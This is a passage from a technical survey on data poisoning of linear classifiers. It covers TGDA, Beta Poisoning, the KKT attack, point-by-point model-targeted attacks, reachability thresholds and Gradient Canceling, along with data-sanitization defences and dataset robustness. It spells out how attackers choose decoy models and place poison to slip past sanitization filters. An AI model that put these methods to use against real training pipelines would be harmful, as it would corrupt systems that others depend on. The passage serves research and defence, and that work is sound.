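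When Lu and colleagues gave TGDA a shared loss, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.02 points instead of 2.79, and did not lower the accuracy of neural networks. Yet the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 points in 0.7 hours. One likely reason for the difference is that TGDA keeps the correct label on every image, while a min-max attacker can also choose the label, and a mislabelled example with a high loss usually moves the decision boundary in the wrong direction. A shared loss therefore seems reasonable for convex models when the attacker controls the labels, and poor elsewhere.

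*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) later fixed part of the problem by choosing a bad model in advance and allowing only poisoned points that have a low loss under it. This rules out points that every model, including the bad one, would fit poorly. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the improved version matched TGDA against logistic regression, but took 19 hours.

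### Poisoning linear classifiers without the two-level problem

Cinà and colleagues argue that for linear classifiers all this machinery is unnecessary. Their density method, Beta Poisoning, which puts mislabelled points where the other class is densest, took seconds where hypergradient attacks took up to several hours. It estimates the density at a point x as the average of

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h)

over the available examples xᵢ of the class under attack, where h is the average distance between pairs of them.

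The method works because a linear classifier has only one straight boundary, so it cannot separate a small cluster of mislabelled points from the class around them. Training must either leave those points misclassified or move the boundary and misclassify genuine examples. Once the cluster contains enough poisoned points, moving the boundary gives the lower total loss.

However, the experiments compare Beta Poisoning with particular bilevel solvers, not with the best solution of the bilevel problem. In Cinà and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration, the highest validation loss is in a corner far from where their method puts its points. Given how much KFAC improved on an earlier solver, matching a solver's results is weak evidence that an attack is close to the optimum.

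Beta Poisoning also leaves obvious traces. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) observed that the poisoned points cluster near the average of the class under attack. One of their defences flags examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small. Another uses distances from the class averages. Both caught every poisoned example on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean ones. However, Gulciftci and Gursoy designed these defences for this one attack, and an attacker who knew about them could spread the points out, though the attack would then do less damage.

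### Searching for the best possible attack

All the methods so far produce an attack without showing how much more damage another attack could do. Defenders need an upper limit on that damage. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, from November 2026, is the most direct attempt to compute one for logistic regression.

The attacker in this work adds a fixed number of examples with prescribed labels, split equally between the classes, and chooses their features between 0 and 1 to maximize the loss on the clean training data. The victim uses a ridge penalty, so each choice of poison produces exactly one set of trained weights. The researchers can therefore replace training with the condition that the gradient of the victim's training objective is zero, without changing the solutions.

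This condition is still hard to handle, because it contains the probabilities that the model assigns to each label and the products of those probabilities with the unknown features. For each example, let u be −m, so that its loss is log(1 + eᵘ), and let α be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The reformulation treats α as a free variable and uses the inequality

log(1 + eᵘ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αu ≥ 0

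The left side is zero only when α is the correct probability for that u. The researchers require the sum of these expressions over all examples to be at most zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must be zero, so every α is correct. Using the zero-gradient condition, they make this single requirement convex. They then replace the features x of each poisoned point with the product αx as the variable, which makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The only non-convex part left is one equation for each poisoned point.

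A global solver can divide the ranges of the variables into smaller and smaller boxes and compute an upper limit on the attacker's objective in each box. It reports the best attack found so far and a limit that no attack can exceed. The attack is provably optimal when its objective value equals that limit.

The researchers tried this on eight datasets, adding poison equal to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clean training data. They ran the old and new formulations, each with a basic and a tighter set of limits on the variables, and gave the solver an hour per run. The solver did not prove an attack optimal in any of the 128 runs.

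The new formulation did give better limits on the loss an attack can cause. A simple limit needs no solver. The victim can always set every weight to zero, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example. For a dataset of forged banknotes with 5% poison, the training set had 433 examples, so the loss could not exceed about 300. The best attack found reached a loss of 210. The old formulation never improved on the simple limit in an hour, while the new one lowered it to about 249. The best possible attack could therefore be at most 18% stronger than the one already found, instead of 43%. Across all datasets and budgets, this gap ranged from 4% to 78% with the new formulation and from 4% to 227% with the old one. The new formulation's advantage generally shrank as the budget grew.

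Finding a damaging attack was far easier than proving a limit on the damage. A local solver, started from five random points, needed less than a second on average for seven of the datasets. With 5% poison, its attacks lowered accuracy by 13 points on the banknotes, 26 points on the spam data and 1.4 points on a set of breast-cancer biopsies.

Even a tight limit on the loss would not determine how many mistakes an attacker can cause. On the spam data, raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the average loss from about 908 to 998, but the accuracy drop stayed between 26 and 27 points. The extra poison mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its predictions.

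The poisoned points make the proofs difficult. The researchers could narrow the range of the clean examples' scores to between 5% and 38% of its original width, but the probabilities α for the poisoned points could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. These probabilities are the variables in the remaining non-convex equations, so the solver has to keep dividing their ranges, and each additional poisoned point adds another equation to the search.

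## How much poisoned data does a chosen bad model require?

An attacker can avoid much of the difficulty of the two-level problem by first choosing a bad model's weights and then looking for data that make training produce them. Zhao and colleagues' label-flipping attack already aimed at target weights, but it could change only labels. An attacker who adds whole examples has more freedom and can work out in advance how many a given target needs.

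Let w be the target weights, g the average gradient of the loss on the clean examples at w, and h the average gradient on the poisoned examples at the same weights. Training can settle at w only if the two cancel:

g + εh = 0

A ridge penalty adds its own gradient to g. Because w is fixed, g is a constant that the attacker can compute in one pass through the clean data. The attacker can then check whether some poisoned examples satisfy the equation without retraining or computing an inverse Hessian. If the training loss is convex, any weights that satisfy the equation minimize it.

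### The KKT attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built the KKT attack on this condition and named it after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, so it is a perfect-knowledge attack.

They call the target weights decoy parameters. A good decoy makes many mistakes on test data but still has a low loss on the clean training data. If its clean loss is high, some other weights will probably fit the combined data better, and training will find those instead. The attacker makes a decoy as follows:

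1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Take the test examples that this model fits worst, give them the opposite labels, and add several copies of each to the clean data.
3. Train a second model on the enlarged set and use its weights as the decoy.

The flipped examples raise the test error. They raise the clean loss only a little, because the first model already had a fairly low loss on the flipped labels. Leaving regularization aside, the decoy's average clean loss exceeds the first model's by at most the first model's average loss on the flipped examples, times the ratio of flipped to clean examples. If there are a tenth as many flipped examples as clean ones, with an average loss of 0.5, the rise is at most 0.05. (In describing their experiments, Koh and colleagues give the opposite selection rule, keeping examples whose flipped labels have a high loss, so it is unclear which rule they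 ran.)

The flipped examples serve only to make the decoy, so they don't count towards the budget. For a set of Enron emails, Koh and colleagues generated 99 decoys by varying the number of copies and the cut-off for the loss. They discarded any decoy that another beat on both test error and training loss, attacked with each of the remaining 48, and kept the most damaging result.

In the second stage, the attacker searches for the poisoned data. In an SVM, an example with m below 1 contributes −yx to the gradient, so the cancellation equation is linear in the poisoned features. A standard convex solver can then find the features that come closest to satisfying it. The attacker repeats this for several splits of the budget between the two classes.

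### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker against a linear SVM or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisoned points, one in each class, if the region of allowed points for each class is convex. For the hinge loss, suppose an attack uses 40 positive examples, all with margin m below 1. Each contributes −x to the gradient, so together they contribute −40 times their average. Forty copies of the average point contribute the same amount, and that point also has m below 1 and lies in the allowed region because the region is convex. For the logistic loss, the attacker must use a weighted average. This can reduce the number of copies but never increases it, though the number may be fractional and need rounding.

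The theorem reduces the number of places where the attacker puts poison to two, but a large attack still needs more than two poisoned examples. Using only two places helps the attacker because the search has only two points to optimize, and a program that searches for isolated outliers can miss a tight cluster. If the victim deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

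### What the attack did to data cleaning

Many developers remove suspicious examples before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such defences, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class.

| Defence | What it removes | How the KKT attack avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Points far from the average of their class | Limits the distance during the search |
| Slab | Points far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | Limits this distance too |
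| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Requires a low loss under the decoy |
| SVD | Points far from a low-dimensional subspace that holds most of the data | Concentrates the poison |
| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Concentrates the poison |

Choosing the decoy model first helps an attacker against the loss defence, which judges each point by its loss under the trained model. The attacker would otherwise have to predict that model. A successful attack produces a model close to the decoy, so the attacker can use each point's loss under the decoy instead.

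Against whichever defence worked best, the attack with a 3% budget raised a linear SVM's test error from 2.9% to 22.5% on the Enron emails and from 11.9% to 27.8% on IMDB film reviews, which the SVM classified as positive or negative. An improved gradient attack using influence functions raised the error to 18.3% on Enron and was too slow to run on IMDB. The KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes using a graphics processor.

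Older attacks failed against the same five defences, so an attack's results against an undefended model are a poor guide to how it would perform against a defended one. All five defences failed against an attacker who planned for them, so a defence's results against older attacks are also a poor guide to how well it would stop such an attacker. However, Koh and colleagues tested the defences one at a time, and their attacker used the test set to choose among the decoys.

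The most damaging attacks did not always reach their decoy models, because aiming for a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a mildly bad one.

### Adding one point at a time

The KKT attack needs a budget before it starts, and gives no assurance that the victim's model will end up near the decoy. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed an attack that fixes both problems for convex learners:

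1. Train a model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
2. Find the allowed example on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the poison and repeat, until the largest excess falls below a chosen tolerance.

Each new example raises the current model's training loss by more than the target's, which makes the target a relatively better fit. With a strongly convex penalty such as ridge, the attack converges to any target that training on some dataset could produce. After T poisoned points, the largest excess is at most

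(D + R(T)) / (γT)

where D is the target's total loss on the clean data minus the clean model's, R(T) grows only as fast as log T, and γ is a constant for the given target and task.

The proof treats each poisoned point as one round of a game in which the victim retrains on all the data so far. A standard result in online learning limits how far such a learner's total loss can exceed that of any fixed weights. If the target kept having a much lower loss than the victim's current model on each new point, the victim's excess loss would eventually exceed that limit. D appears in the bound because the clean model starts with a lower loss than the target on the clean data. A target with a low clean loss is therefore easier to reach, which supports the way Koh and colleagues choose decoys.

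Suya and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of poisoned points by comparing the target with any rival set of weights that fits the clean data better. If the rival's total clean loss is 500 lower, and no single point's loss can be more than 2 higher under the rival than under the target, the attacker needs at least 250 points. With fewer, the rival has the lower training loss whatever the poison is, so training cannot end at the target. Regularization slightly changes the 500 and the 2. Every such rival gives a valid limit, so the researchers tried all the intermediate models from their attack and kept the highest limit.

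They tested linear SVMs on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs with features from a neural network. For each target model, they ran their own attack until the trained model was close to the target, then gave the KKT attack the same number of poisoning points.

| Data and target's test error | Points used (ε) | Accuracy drop, Suya and colleagues | Accuracy drop, KKT attack | Lower limit on points |
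|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% | 1,737 (13%) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 874 |
| Digits, 10% | 5,458 (42%) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3,850 |
| Digits, 15% | 6,192 (48%) | 13.0 | 16.2 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 (2%) | 8.7 | 8.2 | 15 |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 (5%) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 45 |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 (9%) | 26.8 | 26.7 | 83 |

The lower limits are between 47% and 79% of the number of poisoned points used, so no attack could produce the same models with much less than half that number. Each limit applies only to one set of weights, so a different model with the same test error might need fewer.

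The KKT and point-by-point attacks did about equally well against SVMs, but the KKT attack failed against logistic regression, where its search is no longer convex. With 181 poisoned points on Dogfish, the KKT attack left accuracy at 99.5%, slightly above the clean 98.5%, while the point-by-point attack lowered it to 72.5%. The point-by-point attack has to retrain the victim's model after every addition, but adding two copies of each point at a time halved the running time on the digits and barely changed the damage.

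Both attacks assume the learner can choose any weights, but traffic models often have constraints, such as upper and lower bounds on how long a signal stays green. When a constraint takes effect, the trained solution can have a kink, like |x| at zero, where there is no ordinary derivative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one-sided derivatives instead in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, and gave conditions under which their attack converges to any attainable target. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems.) They demonstrated the attack on an SVM that detects lane changes. Their attacker alters existing data instead of adding to it, so the result does not establish how many new examples a target needs.

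### The reachability threshold

Suya and colleagues could not calculate their lower limit for logistic regression, because they had no reliable way to find the point that most favours the target. In 2023, Lu and colleagues derived a limit that requires neither a search nor any training. Take the dot product of the cancellation equation with the target weights:

w·g + ε(w·h) = 0

If w·g is positive, the clean data push the weights inward, against the target direction. The poison has to supply an equal outward push.

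For two-class logistic regression, let z = yx be an example's signed features, so that m = w·z. The example's gradient is −z/(1 + eᵐ), and its outward push is therefore

m / (1 + eᵐ)

An example that the target misclassifies has a negative m and pushes inward. One that the target classifies correctly pushes outward, but the push fades as m grows, because the example's loss is already close to zero. The push is 0.27 at m = 1, only 0.14 at m = 3, and almost nothing at m = 10. Its maximum is about 0.278, at m ≈ 1.28. However extreme its features are, one example cannot contribute more than that, so the budget must satisfy

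ε ≥ τ, where τ = max(w·g / 0.278, 0)

For a two-class linear model with unrestricted features, a budget of τ, the reachability threshold, is also sufficient. The attacker can put every poisoned example at the same point, with signed features equal to a multiple of g, scaled so that m is 1.28. If w·g is negative, the clean data already push outward, and any budget above zero is enough. The hinge loss also has a threshold, with a maximum push of 1 instead of 0.278.

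The threshold is a special case of Suya and colleagues' lower limit, where the rival is a slightly shrunken copy of the target. When features are unrestricted, a budget of τ is also sufficient, so no other rival could give a higher limit.

### A worked example

Suppose each clean example has a single feature and z = yx = 1. Any positive weight classifies all the examples correctly, and any negative weight misclassifies them all. If the target weight is −1, the clean gradient is −1/(1 + e⁻¹) = −0.731, so w·g is 0.731 and τ is 0.731/0.278, or about 2.63. The attacker needs 263 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

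A target of −0.1 makes the same predictions with less confidence. The clean gradient is −0.525, w·g is 0.0525, and τ falls to about 0.19. The attacker needs fewer examples but has to place them ten times further out, at z = −12.8 instead of −1.28.

If features must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker can't do this. The best poison is then z = −1. Each such example contributes 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475 to the gradient, while each clean example contributes 0.525 in the opposite direction. The attacker therefore needs 0.525/0.475, or about 1.1, poisoned examples per clean example.

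| Target weight | Budget, unbounded features | Where the poison lies | Budget, features within [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | z = −1.28 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | z = −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | z = −128 | 1.01 |

With bounded features, the budget here is e^|w| for target weights down to about −1.28. Below that, the best poison lies inside the allowed range, so the limit on features makes no difference and the budget is τ. Either way the budget is above 1, so the poisoned examples must outnumber the clean ones even when the target weight is close to zero. With unbounded features, the attacker can make the budget arbitrarily small by choosing a target weight closer to zero.

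The threshold is therefore defined for a particular set of weights, not for a particular drop in accuracy. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), which calculates the smallest training set that teaches a learner a chosen model, similarly distinguishes teaching exact weights from teaching only the decision boundary, which stays the same when the weights are multiplied by any positive number. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points in which a target with twice the clean model's weights requires a budget of 67%, even though it makes the same predictions as the clean model, so a high τ may only mean that the target is overconfident.

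### Least squares has no threshold

Under squared loss, if the target model predicts s for an example whose response is y, that example's outward push is s(y − s), which grows without limit as y does. Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker with unrestricted data can reach any target weights with any nonzero amount of poisoned data, and that adding a penalty on the weights does not prevent this.

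In the earlier example, a line is fitted to 100 points with y = x and x = ±1. To turn its slope from 1 to −1, the attacker has to cancel a total clean gradient of −200. One point at (10, −30) does this, because the target model predicts −10 there and the point's gradient is (−10 + 30) × 10 = 200. This is a budget of 1%. With more clean data, a single point further away could achieve the same result with a smaller budget.

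In Lu and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the attack reached the target line at every budget, with the poison further from the clean data when the budget was smaller. Limiting x and y makes a minimum budget necessary again. If both must stay between −1 and 1, each poisoned point can push outward by at most 0.25, while each clean point in this example pushes inward by 2. A slope of −1 then requires a budget of 8, such as 800 points at (−0.5, 1).

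### Gradient Canceling

To test the threshold, Lu and colleagues developed Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack that works with any differentiable loss. It allows all the poisoned examples to differ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose target weights and calculate the average clean gradient g at those weights.
2. Copy a random sample of clean training examples, as many as the budget allows.
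3. Calculate the copies' average gradient h at the target weights.
4. Change the copies' features by gradient descent to reduce the length of g + εh, and move them back into the allowed range if there is one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 1,000 rounds, keeping the labels unchanged.
6. Train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data to measure the damage.

The target model usually comes from parameter corruption, a method that directly edits a trained model's weights to raise its loss. A limit on the relative size of the edit controls how bad the target is. An outsider can't overwrite the victim's weights this way, but the method produces much worse targets than label flipping does.

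The first test used a tiny dataset based on the logical OR function, with four points in two dimensions, each repeated 50 times with a little noise. Logistic regression classified the clean data perfectly. The researchers tried a grid of target models that misclassified everything, and Gradient Canceling brought accuracy down to 0% only when the budget was at least τ. Tests with ten artificial features and with the digits 1 and 7 gave similar results, although the attack tended to need a budget somewhat above τ as the number of features grew, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the harder search.

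They then attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with a target that lowered accuracy by 70.87 points. For comparison, they also ran TGDA and gradient matching. Gradient matching is adapted from targeted poisoning and aligns the poison's gradient with one that would make the model worse. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Attack | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
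|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| Gradient matching | 3.33 | 8.14 | 12.13 |
| Gradient Canceling | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Gradient Canceling, features clipped to the clean range | 11.28 | 26.77 | 28.99 |
| Gradient Canceling, target weights halved | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |

A drop of 22.97 points at a budget of 3% is eight times what TGDA achieved, and about four times the 5.40 points that Liao and colleagues later reached by giving TGDA a better solver. The poison from earlier attacks was clearly not the most damaging possible for this model.

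However, the 22.97-point drop depends on pixel values outside the range of the clean images. An ordinary image file can't contain such values, so the clipped result of 11.28 points is a better estimate for an attacker who submits pictures. That is still four times the drop from TGDA. The attacker also knows the training data and the victim's model.

Halving the target weights does not change the target's predictions, but it almost doubled the damage at a 3% budget. The calculated threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, as the one-feature example suggests it should. Both thresholds are far above the budget of 0.03, yet the attacks still did great damage. A budget below the threshold τ prevents training from settling exactly at the target, but the model can still move a long way towards it. Koh and colleagues saw the same with their ambitious decoys.

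Defences reduced the damage without eliminating it. Sever, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, cut the accuracy drop at 3% poison from about 23 points to 12.81, but it cut the clipped attack's drop only from 11.28 to 9.66. Clipping makes the poison weaker but harder to detect. With a poison budget of 0.8%, a defence that trains separate models on 1,200 parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote reduced the drop from 8.25 points to 4.68. It also lowered accuracy by about one point when there was no attack.

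### Thresholds with ten classes

The threshold of 1.15 comes from two-class theory and is less firm for ten classes. With ten classes, one example can contribute up to about 1.10 along the target direction instead of 0.278, which lowers the proven minimum budget from 1.15 to about 0.29. An attack that meets this minimum may still fail. Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better.

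Their own data show that the two-class value is not a hard limit here. TGDA produced a model with an accuracy drop of 8.97 points using a poison budget of 100%, less than half the 233% threshold that the two-class formula gives for that model. When Gradient Canceling targeted the same model with the same budget, accuracy fell by only 5.53 points. Suitable poison existed, at least approximately, but Gradient Canceling did not find it, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a target model is unreachable.

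### Why the condition is not sufficient for neural networks

A neural network's last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. The multiclass threshold applies to that layer, so a poisoning budget below it cannot make the target weights stationary. Meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because the same poisoned examples also have to cancel the gradients in all the earlier layers, and they can give the last layer only features that the network can compute from a valid input. Even if all the gradients cancel, training from new initial weights may end at a different local minimum.

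Choosing a target is also harder for neural networks. Lu and colleagues noted in 2022 that these networks seem robust to label flips, which are usually used to produce decoy parameters for linear models. Parameter corruption avoids this problem, and Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of neural networks, though at small budgets the drop was much smaller than for logistic regression.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies the threshold to ResNet-18, where the bad model has to misclassify only one chosen image. Its target weights come from a single training step towards the wrong label. For the easiest and hardest wrong labels in each class, the average thresholds ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the attacks' 1% budget, yet the average success rates ranged from 57% to 99%. The threshold was still useful for ranking these labels by difficulty, since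 in eight of the ten classes the label with the lower success rate had the higher average threshold.

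## Why are some linear models and datasets easy to poison and others not?

With a poisoning budget of 3%, the best known attacks reduce the accuracy of a linear spam filter by more than 30 percentage points, but they reduce the accuracy of a linear model that separates handwritten 6s from 9s by less than 3. Both models are convex learners, so convexity alone cannot explain the difference. The damage also depends on the data and on the range of inputs the attacker may submit.

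### What exposes a convex learner

Convexity makes effective poison easy to compute, because training has one predictable minimum and exact derivatives. These advantages are not essential, since furthest-first label flipping and Beta Poisoning don't use such derivatives but did about as much damage to linear SVMs as optimized attacks.

The shape of the model and the loss function matter more. A linear classifier has one boundary for all inputs, so fitting a few mislabelled examples changes its other predictions too. Its loss on a badly fitted point can also grow without limit, which is how one point could flatten a regression line.

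A learner that minimized the number of errors instead of the sum of losses would be much harder to poison. Suppose some linear rule classifies 100 clean examples perfectly and an attacker adds three more. That rule makes at most three errors on the 103 examples, so the rule with the fewest errors also makes at most three, wherever the attacker puts the poison. With enough data, its test error would be at most about 3%.

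Diochnos proves that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for rules that only check whether every feature on some list is present. Practical learners instead minimize a convex loss, which gives large errors more weight than small ones.

### How random label noise can defeat a convex loss

Convex losses can fail even when label errors are random. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that random label flips, at any rate between 0 and 50%, can make a linear model misclassify half of a dataset that another linear rule fits perfectly. They studied boosting, which combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote, and this vote is a linear model whose features are the classifiers' outputs.

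The construction needs only four examples, all positive, with two features and a boundary through the origin. One example lies far from the origin and three lie close to it, at a distance that depends on the loss and the flip rate. For the logistic loss and a flip rate of 10%, the following positions work:

| Example | Copies | Features | Score with weights (50, 0) | Score with the trained weights (2.45, 9.27) |
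|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | (1, 0) | 50 | 2.45 |
| Penalizer | 2 | (0.02, −0.02) | 1 | −0.14 |
| Puller | 1 | (0.02, 0.1) | 1 | 0.98 |

A rule that uses only the first feature classifies all four examples correctly. But it needs a first weight of 50 to give the three nearby examples a score of 1. One in ten labels on the large-margin example is wrong, and at that weight each wrong label has a loss of about 50. Training avoids these large losses by keeping the first weight small and raising the second. For each unit of the second weight, the puller's score rises by 0.1 while each penalizer's falls by only 0.02, so the total loss goes down. At the minimum loss, both penalizers are misclassified.

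More data would not help, because these weights minimize the expected loss. Long and Servedio also proved that stopping training early does not help. They used a different set of examples to show that a fixed limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values does not help either. Their proof requires a smooth loss, so it does not formally cover SVMs. But on the same four examples, the hinge loss is minimized at the weights (1, 9.8), which also misclassify the penalizers.

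Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that linear models cause the failure, not the loss or the algorithm. The example supports only part of this argument, because the failure there requires both a linear model and a convex loss. A model that could score each example separately would classify all four correctly, giving each a score of log 9, or about 2.2, which is the best fit to labels that are positive 90% of the time. But a linear model trained to minimize the number of errors would also succeed, since random flips do not change which rule has the fewest expected errors.

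This is a worst-case result on data built to produce the failure. Long and Servedio also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no features. An equal vote of all the features fitted the original labels perfectly, but after 10% random flips, three standard boosting algorithms had average training errors of 27% to 33%. Label flips do less damage on ordinary data. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, flipping 10% of the MNIST labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 4 points. However, even when the data don't have an unlucky shape, a poisoner can produce the same effect by adding mislabelled points far from the boundary.

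### The same attacks on seven datasets

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with a poisoning budget of 3% and no defence. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The four attacks usually did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

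To explain the variation, they measured three quantities along the direction of the clean model's weights, w:

- The separation is the distance between the average values of w·x for the two classes.
- The spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes.
- The permitted range is the difference between the largest and smallest values of w·x that a valid input can have.

Rescaling the weights changes all three quantities without changing any predictions, so only their ratios are comparable between datasets. The table gives the ratios for the SVM. Adult is a set of census records, and the filtered version of Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary.

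| Data | Clean SVM error | Added error, SVM (points) | Added error, logistic regression (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
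| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Datasets lost little accuracy when the distance between their classes was large relative to the range permitted for poisoned points. For the digits 6 and 9, the permitted range is only about four times the distance between the classes. For Enron, it is about a hundred times that distance, so a poisoned email can be far more extreme than a typical one.

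A model's clean accuracy is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to poisoning. The filtered Enron emails were the easiest data to classify, yet poisoning damaged accuracy on them the most. The Adult model already misclassified about a fifth of examples without poisoning, and poisoning lowered its accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

The ratios do not predict damage perfectly. With logistic regression, Adult had a lower ratio of separation to spread than Dogfish (4.62 against 5.03) but lost much less accuracy. The Adult figures also depend on Suya and colleagues' choice to calculate the ratios only from test examples that the clean model classified correctly. When all test examples are included, Adult's ratios match its final error rate but not the error that the poison added. The choice is reasonable, since poison can add errors only where the model was right before, but seven datasets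 are too few to be conclusive.

The benchmark also doesn't prove that the digits are safe, because a better attack might exist. Some independent evidence suggests that they are hard to poison. The point-by-point attack came with a lower limit on the amount of poison needed to produce one model with 5% error on the digits 1 and 7. That limit is more than twice this 3% budget, but it applies only to that model.

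### Why separation and range matter

Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for one simple kind of data. Each example has a single feature, which is normally distributed within each class. The classes are equally common and have the same spread. The learner minimizes the hinge loss, but its weight must be +1 or −1, so it can choose only where the boundary lies and which side is positive. Poisoned points must lie between −u and u.

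When poison points must lie between −u and u, the attacker can provably do the most damage by placing them all at the two ends, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u. If the range is small, the poison can only shift the decision boundary, but if it is large enough, the poison can reverse the sign of the weight, which makes the model get almost everything wrong.

Suppose the class averages are −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the budget is 3%. The clean error is 2.28%. With u = 10, the best attack moves the boundary by only 0.12 and raises the error to 2.36%. Reversing the weight would add about 2.92 to the average loss on the clean data. It would also reduce the average loss on the poisoned points from 1 + u to zero, which is a reduction of 0.03(1 + u) per clean example. This reduction exceeds the increase on the clean data once u passes about 96, and the error then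 jumps to 97.7%. If the class averages are −1 and 1 instead, u has to reach only about 53 for the weight to reverse.

The sudden jump occurs partly because the weight is fixed, whereas a real SVM could also shrink its weight towards zero. Real data can also be far from normal. If Enron's two classes were normal with the same ratio of separation to spread, the clean error would be about 28%, ten times the actual figure. So the theorem gives a reason to expect these quantities to matter, but it cannot predict the damage on Enron.

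Suya and colleagues also derived a limit that holds for any data distribution. Training on the poisoned data finds the weights with the lowest combined loss, so that loss cannot exceed what the clean model would have on the same data. Each misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. With enough data and regularization set aside, it follows that

test error ≤ clean model's average loss + ε × (1 + permitted range)

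With a clean loss of 0.05, a range of 10 and a budget of 3%, the error cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.03 × 11, or 38%. With a range of 100, the formula gives 308%, which is uninformative because error can never exceed 100%. A small range can therefore guarantee some robustness, but a model with a large range is not necessarily fragile.

### Changing the features or the permitted range

Correlations across datasets could have other causes, so experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. Suya and colleagues did this with the digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed, and the damage also changed gradually.

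They also defended the Enron model with two filters that remove points far from the class averages. This raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The attack then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters, so the filters prevented only about 6 of the 32 points of added error. The digits 4 and 9 have a similar ratio of separation to range, at 0.14, but the attack raised their error by only 6.6 points. The poor separation of the Enron classes relative to their spread therefore probably accounts for much of the remaining increase.

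Better features raise both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from LeNet, an older and smaller image network, and from ResNet-18 at several stages of its training. The attacker could give each feature any value within the range of the clean data. As the network improved, the two ratios rose and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. The results were similar when the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships.

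These results suggest a practical defence, which is to train a linear model on features from a good existing network. The defence depends on the network itself being free of poison. The near-perfect correlation comes from a handful of networks on one pair of classes, and because both ratios rose together, this experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The damage that no learner can avoid

The Enron result depends on the learner as well as the data. Theorists study what an attacker could do to the best possible learner to find out how much damage is unavoidable. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a model in which each training example has a fixed chance of being corrupted, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can replace the corrupted examples with anything. They proved that if the corrupted share is e/(1 + e) or more, no learner can guarantee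 an error below e for every distribution of the data. This share corresponds to a budget of e, so in the worst case a budget of 10% makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 10%.

The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. In a simplified version, based on the one Diochnos gives, a filter receives 1,000 clean emails of two kinds. The 900 emails of kind A are legitimate. The 100 of kind B are either all spam or all legitimate, and the filter must learn which.

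| | Clean emails of kind B | The attacker adds | Kind B emails in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
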